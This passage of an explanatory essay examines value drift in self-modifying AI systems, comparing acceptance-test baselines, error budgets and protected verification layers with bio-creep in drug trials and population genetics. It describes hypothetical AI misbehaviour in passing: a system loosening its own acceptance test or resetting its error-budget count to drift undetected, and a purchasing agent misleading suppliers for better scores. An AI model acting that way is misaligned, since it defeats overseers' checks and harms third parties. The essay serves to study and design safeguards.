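Gong and colleagues list other things that could go wrong besides intent drift, including errors that build on earlier errors, contaminated experience, weakening safeguards, distorted evaluation of updates, and risks that pass to successors. They locate these problems in an agent's stored state, its model, the feedback it receives, its computing environment, and the procedures that produce further updates. The experiments above mainly cover the first three. Gong and colleagues also warn that similar failures in several successors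 do not prove inheritance, since the failures may have a common cause instead.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe drift without an attacker as a "possible mechanism". They found little evidence about whether a repair lasts once an agent starts updating itself again, and they ask for measurements over whole sequences of updates. Nobody can say how common this kind of drift is until researchers make such measurements on systems in ordinary use.

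## Which acceptance rules limit the drift?

Suppose an acceptance test tolerates a loss of up to ε (epsilon) points relative to its baseline. If the baseline is the latest version, each adopted proposal can lower the score by another ε, and after T adopted proposals the total loss can reach

**Tε**

If the baseline is always the original version, the total loss can't exceed ε, however many proposals the system adopts.

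The original baseline does not protect later improvements, though. If the purchasing system's safety score rises from 70 to 90, a proposal that lowers it to 69 still passes. Testers can prevent this by requiring each proposal to score within ε of the best version adopted so far.

| Baseline | Lowest possible score after T adopted proposals |
|---|---|
| Latest version | Original score − Tε |
| Original version | Original score − ε |
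| Every adopted version | Highest score so far − ε |

These limits assume perfect measurement, but the choice of baseline also matters when the test is noisy. In the earlier example, the system lost 9.8 points over 1,000 proposals, each a loss of 0.02 points if accepted. If the same test compared every proposal with the original instead of the latest version, the system would lose only about 2 points, and about 3 after 10,000 proposals. With this baseline, the small losses add up to a difference that the test can detect. Once the system is 2 points below the original, another harmful proposal passes only about 2% of the time.

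This calculation assumes that testers run the original again for each comparison. If they measure it only once and the result is a point too low, every later comparison will favor the proposal by a point too much.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians had to think about baselines long before AI developers did. When a proven treatment for a serious illness exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In such a non-inferiority trial, the new drug can be accepted even if it is worse by up to the margin mentioned earlier. But if each accepted drug becomes the comparator for the next trial, effectiveness could decline until doctors are prescribing something that hardly works. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep.

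Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, trace the concern to a 2003 paper by D'Agostino and colleagues. Members of the US Congress later came to share the concern, which led Congress's audit office to examine how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used non-inferiority trials between 2002 and 2009.

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of eleven trials to find out when bio-creep would happen. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had events such as deaths at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the ten later trials compared a new drug with an approved one, and the new drug had to retain at least half of the approved drug's estimated benefit. A drug counted as ineffective if placebo patients would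 have events at no more than 1.1 times the rate of patients taking it.

Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. Ineffective drugs won approval in at most 6% of the series, and in fewer than 1% in most settings. It made little difference whether the comparator was the approved drug with the best estimated effect or the one that gave an ineffective drug the best chance of approval.

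The results were worse when a drug's effect changed between trials. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%, as might happen if patients who respond well stop volunteering for research. Ineffective drugs then won approval in up to 16.3% of the series. A poor drug seems about as good as its comparator in patients whom neither can help, so researchers credit it with the benefits that the comparator showed in earlier patients.

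Larger trials reduced this problem but didn't solve it. With five times as many events per trial, the highest rate of approving ineffective drugs fell from 6.0% to 1.0% when effects were constant, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when the share of responsive patients was falling.

An AI system's test tasks can change in a similar way. If fewer and fewer of them give the purchasing system a chance to pay an unapproved invoice, it becomes harder to tell a version that would pay one from a version that wouldn't.

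The finding that bio-creep is rare also depends on how the simulations set the effects of new drugs. Most of them drew these effects from a fixed distribution, so a weak comparator did not make the next candidate weaker. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried centring the effects of new drugs slightly below that of the current standard. When the share of responsive patients was falling, ineffective drugs then won approval in 23% of the series, compared with none under the fixed distribution in the same setting. A self-modifying system is closer to this case, because it builds each proposal on the latest version, and the proposal inherits whatever that version has lost.

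Overestimating the first drug's effect also made it easier for every later drug to pass. In one setting, 19 of 1,000 series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. In those series, the first trial estimated on average that placebo patients had events at about 1.9 times the rate of treated patients, compared with 1.7 in the other series. Both estimates were too high. When the analysis ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's estimated effect, ineffective drugs were approved in as many as 48% of the series.

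Gladstone and Vach examined the margins of 174 real trials. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments were at least slightly worse than the old ones, then simulated each trial to see what share of the treatments that passed were worse. The median was 56%, so the typical margin filtered out only some of the inferior treatments. This result depends on the assumed 69%, but it shows that a typical margin does little to stop small losses. A slightly worse drug is usually still effective, so the result is compatible with ineffective drugs rarely winning approval.

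Researchers have proposed two remedies that avoid a moving baseline. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins for migraine-prevention drugs at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes finding the shortest treatment that still works by comparing all the durations in one trial, instead of shortening the treatment over a series of trials. Both remedies are easier to apply to software, because developers can run the original version next to every candidate without depriving a patient of treatment.

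### Automatic updates to medical software

In diagnostic software, the drug problem becomes close to that of a self-modifying system. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers agree on an update procedure in advance and then change their software without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated six such procedures.

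The simulated software classified patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity was the share of ill patients it detected, and its specificity was the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one rose. Because the true values were unknown, most of the procedures required statistical evidence that an update was acceptable.

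In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed a slightly worse model in each of 200 rounds. The proposals alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity, each time by 0.025, while raising the other by 0.0125. Each step was acceptable alone, but two steps in a row lowered both measures by 0.0125. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average final specificity, and sensitivity was almost the same.

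| Policy | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Compare with the latest model | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Compare with all approved models, limiting the number of bad approvals | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Compare with all approved models, limiting bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 0.782 | 0.799 |
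| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.712 |

Under steady decline, the manufacturer who compared each proposal only with the latest model made about nine updates and lost about seven percentage points on both measures. Comparing each proposal with all approved models prevented nearly all of this loss. Comparing it with the first model also worked, because that model was the best one available.

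In the alternating simulation, a manufacturer that compared updates only with the first model made about 42 updates, including many harmful ones. Once the software had improved, an update could be much worse than the current version and still beat the first model. Comparing updates with the latest model did slightly better than any other policy in this simulation, but it fails when proposals get worse in small, steady steps, which is the pattern that matters most for value drift.

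The two policies that compare an update with all approved models start with the oldest and stop as soon as the update fails a comparison. Both also limit bad approvals. One keeps the expected number below 0.2 in any period of fifteen rounds, and the other relaxes this limit when the manufacturer proves that a new model is better than an earlier benchmark.

This caution mainly delays improvement. When every proposal was four percentage points better than the latest approved model, the cautious policies ended up with almost the same specificity as approving everything, but they took longer to reach it. Their average specificity over the whole run was about 0.755, compared with 0.790 for approving everything.

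As in the drug trials, the safeguards failed when conditions changed. Feng and colleagues simulated models whose ranking kept changing, so an update could look better when the manufacturer tested it but be worse on average. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals then ended with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for never updating. They advise checking that the ranking is fairly stable before relying on either cautious policy.

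### Demanding a measurable improvement

An acceptance test can also require a proposal to beat its baseline by a minimum margin. Suppose the purchasing system adopts a proposal only if it scores at least 2.33 points higher than the latest version, and the standard error is still 1 point. By the noisy-test formula, a change with no effect on the score then passes 1% of the time instead of 50%. Of 1,000 proposals that each lower the score by 0.02 points, about 9 pass instead of 492, and the total loss falls from 9.8 points to about 0.2.

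The rule also rejects most small improvements. A change with a real gain of 0.5 points passes only about 3% of the time instead of 69%, while one with a gain of 3 points still passes 75% of the time. A system that improves mainly through small refinements would nearly stop improving.

The higher threshold hardly helps to tell good changes from bad ones when the changes are very small. If gains and losses of 0.02 points are equally common among the proposals, losses make up 47% of the adopted changes, compared with 49% under the old threshold. The system still loses less, because it adopts fewer changes. The higher threshold is much better at sorting larger changes. With gains and losses of half a point, the share of losses among the adopted changes falls from 31% to about 6%.

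Adopting fewer changes also protects values that the test doesn't measure. If such a value follows the unbiased walk described earlier, cutting the share of neutral proposals that pass from 50% to 1% reduces its typical distance from the start to about one-seventh.

Testers can keep both the low error rate and the small improvements if they use enough tasks. To pass 90% of the proposals that gain half a point, while passing only 1% of those that gain nothing, they need a standard error of about 0.14 points, which takes about 52 times as many tasks.

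### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Even a 1% error rate per proposal is too high for a long enough sequence. If 1,000 useless proposals each have an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one almost certainly will. An error budget instead limits the probability of making any mistake over the system's lifetime.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence that a candidate version scores higher than the current one.

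Before the k-th attempt to confirm a candidate, the system sets an error level αₖ and freezes the candidate. It then tests the candidate on fresh data. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the probability that it passes must be at most αₖ, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The probability of at least one mistake can't be larger than the sum of the probabilities of each mistake, a fact that mathematicians call the union bound. So if δ is the total error budget, the system is safe as long as

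**α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ**

One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly all the terms cancel and the infinite sum is exactly δ. With δ = 0.05, the error level is 0.025 for the first attempt, about 0.008 for the second and about 0.000005 for the hundredth. Failed attempts also count toward k, because each was another chance for a useless candidate to pass by luck.

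With probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change therefore raises the true score. Comparing candidates with the latest version is safe here because the rule tolerates no loss. If each version is better than the one before, the last is also better than the first.

One test that Wu and colleagues use works like a series of bets. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fixed fraction of it, say 20%, on the candidate in every comparison. Its money grows by a factor of 1.2 when the candidate wins and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 when it loses. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are not profitable on average, so the probability of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1/40, or 0.025. The system can therefore check its money at any time and accept the candidate if the total has reached 40 units. At the first attempt, this takes at least 21 wins.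 At the hundredth, the target is 202,000 units, which takes at least 68 wins.

### What the error budget achieved in simulations

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that approximates integrals. Each proposal changed how finely the program divided an interval, and the score was the share of 36 problems it solved within a set tolerance. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals for each of two tolerances.

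With the looser tolerance, a quick screening on eight problems accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. The version with an error budget accepted none and ended with a slightly higher score (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. With the stricter tolerance, screening alone also accepted no non-improving changes, and it reached the same score as the error budget with fewer comparisons.

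These results support careful confirmation more than they support the budget. A simpler rule, which allowed a 5% error rate in every confirmation test, also made no mistakes at either tolerance and needed fewer comparisons.

In another set of simulations, with artificial gains and losses, the budget did reduce mistakes. The system with the budget adopted non-improving changes in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3% to 4% under the simpler rule. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect on the score. When the larger of the possible gains was only 0.10, it also adopted fewer useful changes, about 0.3 per run compared with 1.3 under the simpler rule. This would be a poor trade if the score covered everything that mattered. The trade is less clearly poor for value drift, because a change with no effect on the score may still affect something else.

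Wu and colleagues also ran a short test with a real image classifier. A lower learning rate appeared to improve accuracy by 11.7 percentage points. The gain was 11.9 points in a confirmation test with 25,000 comparisons, so the system adopted the new version. The next candidate appeared to gain 0.4 points, but the gain disappeared in the confirmation test and the system rejected it. Confirmation requires fresh data because the system had picked the best-looking of three candidates, and luck tends to inflate the first score of the candidate that looks best.

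Two attempts are too few to show whether the error budget holds over a long sequence. In the revised paper, the researchers also stopped counting some earlier improvements as certified, because the statistical bounds they had shown did not justify certifying them.

### The cost of certainty

Let μ be a candidate's true gain on a score between 0 and 1, and β the acceptable probability of missing it. For a simple test with a fixed number of paired comparisons, in which both versions do the same task, Wu and colleagues show that the following number is enough:

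**n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²**

Suppose a candidate raises the pass rate by two percentage points (μ = 0.02), and testers want a 90% chance of accepting it (β = 0.1) with a total error budget of 5%. They need about 59,000 paired comparisons at the first attempt and about 126,000 at the hundredth. The number reaches only about 158,000 at the thousandth, but the thousand attempts together take roughly 145 million.

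The formula is cautious because it allows for the most variable results possible. If each version passes half the tasks, independently of the other, a standard approximation gives about 13,000 comparisons for the first attempt. However, a gain of two percentage points is large for this problem, since the harmful proposals in the purchasing example changed the score by only 0.02 points out of 100. Certifying a gain of that size would take about 590 million comparisons at the first attempt under the cautious formula.

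If testers can't increase the number of comparisons, useful changes become less likely to pass with each attempt. With at most 512 comparisons per attempt, the betting test accepted a gain of 0.10 in about 24% of cases at the first attempt, 5% at the tenth and 1% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test would have accepted it in only 4% of cases at the fortieth. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system with a limited amount of evidence per attempt will adopt only finitely many changes. The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when the system will stop adopting them.

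Feng and colleagues had met the same problem with medical software, where an error guarantee with no time limit gradually used up the error budget, so their policies limit mistakes only within a moving window of fifteen rounds. The budget becomes available again as old tests drop out of the window. This lets the manufacturer keep making updates, but it also lets mistakes accumulate over many windows.

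### Two later designs

*Statistical Gödel Machines* leaves open what happens when a system's own changes alter the tasks it later receives. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a test that tries to correct for this. The test runs the latest version and the candidate on the same tasks, computes a cautious lower estimate of the gain, and subtracts a penalty that depends on how much the change shifts the distribution of rewards. The system adopts the change if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance.

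The tolerance ε matters because each modification is compared with the latest version. If ε is greater than zero, every certificate can be correct and the total loss over T modifications can still grow to Tε. An error budget doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how often the test makes mistakes, and accepting a loss within the tolerance isn't a mistake.

Sengupta also spreads the error budget over an unlimited number of attempts by making αₖ proportional to 1/[k ln²(k + 1)]. The constant in front must be chosen carefully, because one natural-looking choice would have exceeded the total budget by about 69% with no visible sign of a problem. He says it is an open question whether the complete system is safe. In his experiments with coding agents, other parts of the design helped one strong model solve four more of 52 problems and another solve five more, but he left this acceptance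 test out of the live runs because it took too long.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a different rule, which separates the tasks an agent currently fails from those it currently solves. A proposed modification may change performance on the solved tasks by no more than a set amount, and its gain on the failed tasks must be large enough to outweigh that whole amount in case it is a loss. For example, suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and average performance on the other 80% may change by up to five percentage points. That change could lower the overall score by four points, so the gain on failed tasks must add more than four points to the overall score, plus an allowance for measurement error.

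Each adopted change therefore comes with a guaranteed minimum gain. Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, these gains add up over the whole sequence, even though each version influences which changes are proposed next. If a rule instead allows each new version to be worse than the latest one by up to a set tolerance, the permitted losses add up.

The drawback is a ceiling on performance. If the rule permits a change of five percentage points and each task is scored only as a success or failure, an agent that already solves more than about 95% of its tasks can't get another change approved, even with perfect measurement. The gain available on the remaining failures is too small to offset the loss the rule assumes. Cai and colleagues raise this ceiling with another rule that subtracts only the losses a candidate actually shows. But as the room for improvement shrinks, any reliable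 rule needs more test runs in the worst case.

An experiment on data-science coding problems shows that a cautious rule can reject many proposals that appear good. Three methods each generated 96 proposals. In a separate audit, between 26% and 39% of each method's proposals appeared to meet the target for improvement. The acceptance test, which used 48 tasks, approved two proposals from one method and none from the others. Additional runs on the audit tasks confirmed that one rejected proposal improved performance on those tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points.

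### Measuring the distance from the start

The rules so far test whether a new version scores well. *SAHOO* also measures how much the new version's answers differ from the initial model's, using a Goal Drift Index. Because the comparison is always with the initial model, many small changes can add up to a detectable difference. The index is a weighted average of changes in meaning (38%), the statistical distribution of answers (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). A run stops if the index exceeds 0.44, a threshold chosen from a small set of trial runs.

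In tests on 189 tasks, the index averaged 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness, and scores improved by 18%, 17% and 4% respectively. However, the experiment included no runs without the safeguards, so it can't show that they prevented any drift. The system also only revised its answers in response to new prompts, which is not self-modification in the sense used here. The basic results are unclear too, because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

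More generally, an index of difference does not distinguish improvement from harm. A corrected answer may differ greatly from the original, while a single false sentence may hardly change the index. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations of the experiment's rules, more than half of them fabrications, even though the average index was well below the threshold. A low index is therefore weak evidence that a system has kept its values. A high index is better used as a reason for people to examine what has changed. *SAHOO* also acknowledges that staying close to the initial model is no protection if that model is already misaligned.

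### Keeping the test out of reach

All these guarantees depend on parts that the system must not change, which Wu and colleagues call the protected verification layer. The layer contains the program that scores candidates, the access to confirmation data, the code that runs the statistical test and the record of the remaining error budget. A system that can loosen its own test can drift without failing it. The record needs protection too, because a system that reset its count of attempts would get a new error budget each time.

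A change to this layer needs a separate justification, because the old test measures whether a candidate performs better on the tasks, not whether a new test would judge later candidates correctly. The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore permits much less self-modification than Schmidhuber's original, which could in principle rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher.

The score also has to keep the same meaning. Suppose the purchasing system passes fifty tests on domestic invoices, and the company then starts buying abroad. The fifty certificates still apply to domestic invoices, but together they don't guarantee how the system will handle foreign ones. Cai and colleagues can extend their guarantee to changing tasks only by subtracting an amount for each shift in the task mix, and enough shifts can cancel all the certified gains.

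A certificate covers only the chosen score, so an error budget doesn't remove the blind spots described earlier. A change that improves the average score by two points may also make a rare disaster more likely, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit such losses.

For medical software, Feng and colleagues suggest letting an automatic policy handle routine updates while human experts do a thorough analysis every couple of years. In a similar review of a self-modifying system, experts could run the original and latest versions on tasks that were never part of the acceptance test. They could then look for changes in values that the acceptance score didn't measure, and decide whether the original is still the right standard.

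## Which population structures limit the drift?

An acceptance test filters proposed changes to a single line of versions. But companies often run thousands of copies of an AI system, so they also have to decide how a change in one copy reaches the others. In nature, how easily harmful mutations spread depends on the size of the population and on whose offspring can replace whom. Developers could structure a population of AI copies in some of the same ways.

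### Size and bottlenecks

By Kimura's formula, a large population keeps out slightly harmful mutations that a small one lets through, although neutral mutations accumulate equally fast in both. To test the effect of population size, biologists bred 35 lines of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* from a common ancestor for 409 generations, keeping 20 lines at one worm per generation, ten at 10 worms and five at 100. In the single-worm lines, the number of offspring fell by 44% and survival to adulthood by 12%. The larger lines showed no significant decline in either.

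According to *Evolution of a Higher Intracellular Oxidizing Environment in Caenorhabditis elegans*, mutations in a population with an effective size of about one accumulate at the neutral rate unless they reduce fitness by more than about 25%. The harmful mutations in the single-worm lines each reduced the number of offspring by an estimated 16% on average, so selection could do little to remove them. The lines of 10 worms had an effective size of about five, which lowers the threshold to about 5%, so selection could remove a typical harmful mutation.

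Mutations that reduce fitness by less than 5% should still have accumulated in the lines of 10 worms, but those worms showed no sign of them. Comfortable laboratory conditions might have hidden the damage, so the biologists also tested the worms in very salty conditions. The single-worm lines did even worse there, but the larger lines still matched their ancestors. Slightly harmful mutations may be rare in these worms, or 409 generations may have produced too few to measure.

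Comparisons between species suggest that small harms matter over longer periods. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes collected growth rates for nearly 1,000 species in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (2022). In the main groups of animals and single-celled predators, a species 100 times as heavy as another typically grows about 60% more slowly relative to its weight. Larger organisms tend to have smaller populations, and Lynch and his co-authors suggest that mutations which slightly reduce growth accumulate in them. Physical limits, such as the supply of nutrients, could also slow growth, but the usual models predict a steeper decline than the one observed.

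An AI system can have many copies and still be a small population in genetic terms. If a company runs a million copies of the purchasing system and updates them all at once, the copies count as one individual. They are identical to one another both before and after the update, so better versions never compete with worse ones, and every change that passes the acceptance test reaches fixation immediately.

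The copies can still be useful for testing proposals. Suppose half of them try a proposal while the others keep the old version, and each copy does one task at which it succeeds about half the time. The difference in success rates between the two groups then has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and a proposal that lowers the success rate by 0.02 points passes the test 42% of the time. If each copy does 100 tasks, the proposal passes only 2% of the time.

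The company could also let each copy modify itself separately. This would create variety, but selection also requires a process that replaces worse versions with better ones. Without that process, a million copies would be a million separate lines of one individual each, like the single-worm lines.

Even a brief bottleneck, a period with very few individuals, can undo much of the advantage of size. Over several generations, the effective population size is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes, which gives small values the most weight. A population with 1,000 members for nine generations and 10 members in the tenth has an effective size of

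**10 / (9/1,000 + 1/10) ≈ 92**

A release cycle can create such a bottleneck. If a developer lets 100 variants of the purchasing system develop and bases the next release on one of them, every later copy inherits that variant's flaws. Choosing the variant with the best safety score may hardly help. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 points and the test has a standard error of 1 point, the top scorer is on average only 0.001 points better than a variant picked at random.

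Populations sometimes recover from bottlenecks. *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution* describes five worm lines with weakened DNA repair that went through bottlenecks for 50 generations. Their average number of offspring fell from 464 in the ancestors to 31, then rose again after the researchers let the populations grow. The researchers also stopped suppressing DNA repair then, so population growth may not have been the only reason for the recovery.

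### Dividing a population into groups

Dividing a population into separate groups doesn't always help contain harmful changes. The geneticist Takeo Maruyama showed that it doesn't alter a mutation's chance of taking over the whole population, provided that migration between the groups leaves the mutation's overall share unchanged. Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*, call this condition sufficiently symmetric migration.

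Suppose a population of 1,000 consists of ten groups of 100 that exchange members symmetrically. A mutation with a 1% disadvantage has about a 4 in 100 billion chance of taking over the population, the same as if it were undivided. Isolating the groups completely confines such a mutation to the group in which it arises, but raises its chance of taking over that group to about 1 in 316.

Maruyama's result has exceptions. Barton (1993) calculated in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population* that beneficial mutations are less likely to spread if whole groups die out at random and others replace them. A company would cause something similar if it shut down one department's copies for reasons unrelated to their quality and replaced them with another department's. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* also predicts that dividing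 a population makes fixation less likely when several beneficial mutations spread at once, because they interfere with each other.

### Stars and single roots

Less symmetric arrangements can change a mutation's chances considerably. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005) introduced evolutionary graph theory to study them in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*. In their model, each individual occupies a position in a network, and the links determine whose offspring can replace whom. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a neighbour. An individual's probability of being the one to reproduce is proportional to its fitness.

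If offspring can replace anyone, the population is well mixed. Let r be the fitness of a single mutant relative to everyone else. Its probability of taking over a well-mixed population of N is

**(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)**

For r = 0.99 and N = 100, this is 0.0101/1.732, or about 0.58%. Kimura's formula gave 0.32% for the same disadvantage. The figure is higher here because individuals in this model vary more in how many offspring they leave, which makes genetic drift stronger.

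Lieberman and colleagues proved that the formula also holds for any network in which every position gets a new occupant equally often, such as a ring or a regular grid. In a star, by contrast, one central position is linked to all the others, which are linked only to it. A mutation that arises at the edge must first take over the centre and then spread outwards, so its fitness matters at both steps. In a large star, r² replaces r in the formula, and the probability falls to about 0.31%.

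In a population with a single root, all lines of descent start from one position, which no other individual's offspring can occupy. A mutation can take over only if it arises at the root. With 100 positions, a mutation that arises at a random position has a 1% chance of taking over, regardless of its effect on fitness.

| Relative fitness of the mutant (r) | Well mixed | Star | Single root |
|---|---|---|---|
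| 0.99 | 0.58% | 0.31% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.01 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 17% | 1% |

The star therefore strengthens selection, while a single root eliminates it. Lieberman and colleagues also described "superstars", which were supposed to strengthen selection without limit, but *On the fixation probability of superstars* (Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) corrected their formula. The better a network suppresses genetic drift, the longer a successful mutation takes to spread through it.

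The star's advantage depends on whether birth or death comes first. If a random individual dies first and its neighbours then compete to fill the gap, the star weakens selection, as Abbara and Bitbol note. This is because nearly all deaths in a star happen at the edge, where the centre is the only neighbour and fills the gap without competition. *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics* (2015) finds the same reversal in almost all small random networks. In *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025), the star goes from strengthening selection to weakening it as the individuals' own death rate changes.

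Abbara and Bitbol's own model does not require choosing between these rules. Each position holds a whole group of microbes, which grows and then exchanges members with other groups. When exchange was frequent, no network made beneficial mutations more likely to spread than in a well-mixed population, and networks in which some groups sent out more or fewer members than they received made them less likely to spread. The star strengthened selection only when exchange was rare and the mutation's advantage was very small.

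Either order of events is possible for copies of an AI system. A copy that scores well could pass its version on to a neighbour, or a developer could first retire a copy and then let its neighbours compete to replace it. A company therefore can't assume that sending all changes through a central copy will filter out the harmful ones.

The figures in the table also assume that a mutation is equally likely to arise in any position. But mutations usually arise during reproduction, and in a star of 100, about 99% of offspring land in the centre, where later offspring soon replace them. The star then blocks almost every mutation. One with r = 0.99 takes over about 0.007% of the time, a neutral one 0.02% and one with r = 1.01 about 0.05%. *Amplifiers of selection* (Adlam, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2015) shows that a star doesn't strengthen selection in the usual sense when mutations arise this way.

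*Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* calls such a structure a suppressor of fixation. It can lead to higher average fitness in the long run than a structure that strengthens selection, because it lets so few harmful mutations spread. However, it also slows progress. In this example, a mutation with a 1% advantage spreads only about a thirtieth as often as in a well-mixed population.

### When weaker selection is safer

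Stronger selection limits the drift if the changes that damage a system's values also slightly lower its score, but worsens it if they raise the score, as when the purchasing system gets better prices by misleading suppliers. A change with a 10% advantage takes over a star-shaped population 17% of the time, but takes over a population with a single root only 1% of the time.

The body has a similar problem with cancer. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster gives the cell an advantage but endangers the body, so biologists have often assumed that tissues should weaken selection among their cells. Hindersin, Werner and colleagues (2016), in *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?*, point out that weaker selection also lets through more mutations that slow cell division. These are probably much more common than mutations that speed it up. They can cause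 a tissue to fail, and some may become dangerous in combination with later mutations.

The best structure depends on how common each kind of mutation is. In a large tissue, a single root lets fewer mutations accumulate than a well-mixed arrangement of N cells if more than about 1/N of new mutations are strongly advantageous. If the mutations are only slightly advantageous, their share has to be larger, since most of them would die out anyway.

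The table allows a similar calculation for AI. Suppose some of the changes that damage a system's values improve its score by 10%, and the others lower it by 1%. A star lets the fewest of these changes spread if less than about 3% of them improve the score, and a single root does if more than about 5% do. Nobody knows the real share, but it may well be above 5%, because several of the experiments described earlier produced agents that became less safe as they got better at their tasks. However, a single root also spreads a genuine 10% improvement only about a ninth as often as a well-mixed population does.

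### Fresh copies from a protected original

A single root gives good protection only if it rarely changes. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* for neutral mutations, which ordinarily accumulate at the mutation rate u. In a population where the offspring of one central individual, the root, supply all the other positions, no mutation can take over if the centre never changes, so the rate is zero. If nearly all reproduction happens in the centre, almost every new mutation spreads to the whole population, and the rate approaches Nu, where N is the number of positions, so a population with 100 positions approaches a hundred times the ordinary rate.

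A company that changes its master version and distributes the result to every copy is close to this worst case. It would be close to the best case if it kept an original unchanged, made each working copy from that original, and later discarded each copy along with any changes the copy had made to itself.

In many animals, the embryo similarly sets aside germ cells, which later give rise to eggs or sperm. Mutations in the skin or liver may harm the animal, but its offspring do not inherit them. Germ cells are not a perfectly protected original, because they also mutate and pass those mutations on to later generations.

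Tissues with a high turnover renew their cells from a protected source. The lining of a mouse's small intestine has tiny pits called crypts. At the bottom of each crypt, about five active stem cells supply about 250 other cells. A neighbour's offspring replaces each stem cell roughly once every ten days. Only mutations in the stem cells can take over the crypt. By Allen and colleagues' formula, neutral mutations take over at a rate of about u/10 per day, however often the other cells divide.

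Five cells are a very small population, though, so selection among them is weak. Hindersin and colleagues suggest that one reason for having more than one stem cell is that the tissue could fail if its only one died. Backups protect a digital original against loss, but every copy still inherits any flaw the original had at the start.

In the noisy-test example, the purchasing system lost 9.8 points over 1,000 proposals. If it returned to its original version after every 50 proposals, its average loss would never exceed about 0.5 points. Restarting would also remove value changes that no test measures, which even a very strict acceptance rule cannot do. But it would remove every improvement too.

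As a compromise, developers could let a working copy go through 50 proposals and then test the combined result against the original. If this larger test had a standard error of 0.1 points, a combined loss of 0.49 points would almost never pass. Twenty of these tests would cover 1,000 proposals and need only twice as many tasks as the 1,000 small tests. The developers would still lose some improvements. If one of the 50 proposals was worth 0.3 points and the rest were harmful, the test would usually reject all 50 unless somebody separated out the useful one.

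### Archives of past versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of earlier versions. It can build a new version on any of them, not just the latest, and it favours those that score well.

An archive can greatly shorten the chain of changes behind each version. Suppose a system chooses the parent of every new version at random from all the versions so far. The k-th version then has a 1/k chance of being among a later version's ancestors. After 1,000 versions, the next one is therefore on average

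**1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5**

steps away from the original, compared with 1,000 steps in a simple chain. If each step costs 0.02 points, the average loss is only 0.15 points. However, the new version also contains only seven or eight steps' worth of improvement.

Favouring versions with high scores recovers some of this progress, because the system then builds more often on its best work. It also makes the archive a population under selection, so changes that exploit the test's flaws can spread.

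If somebody discovers a harmful change, developers can continue from a branch of the archive that never had it, but they give up the later improvements on the affected branch.

### Merging separate lines

Sex counters Muller's ratchet by recombining genomes, and bacteria can get a similar effect by taking up DNA from dead cells. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* explains that dividing a population can make mutations accumulate faster by strengthening genetic drift. But isolated groups accumulate different mutations, so if they share a pool of DNA, they can use each other's intact genes to replace damaged ones.

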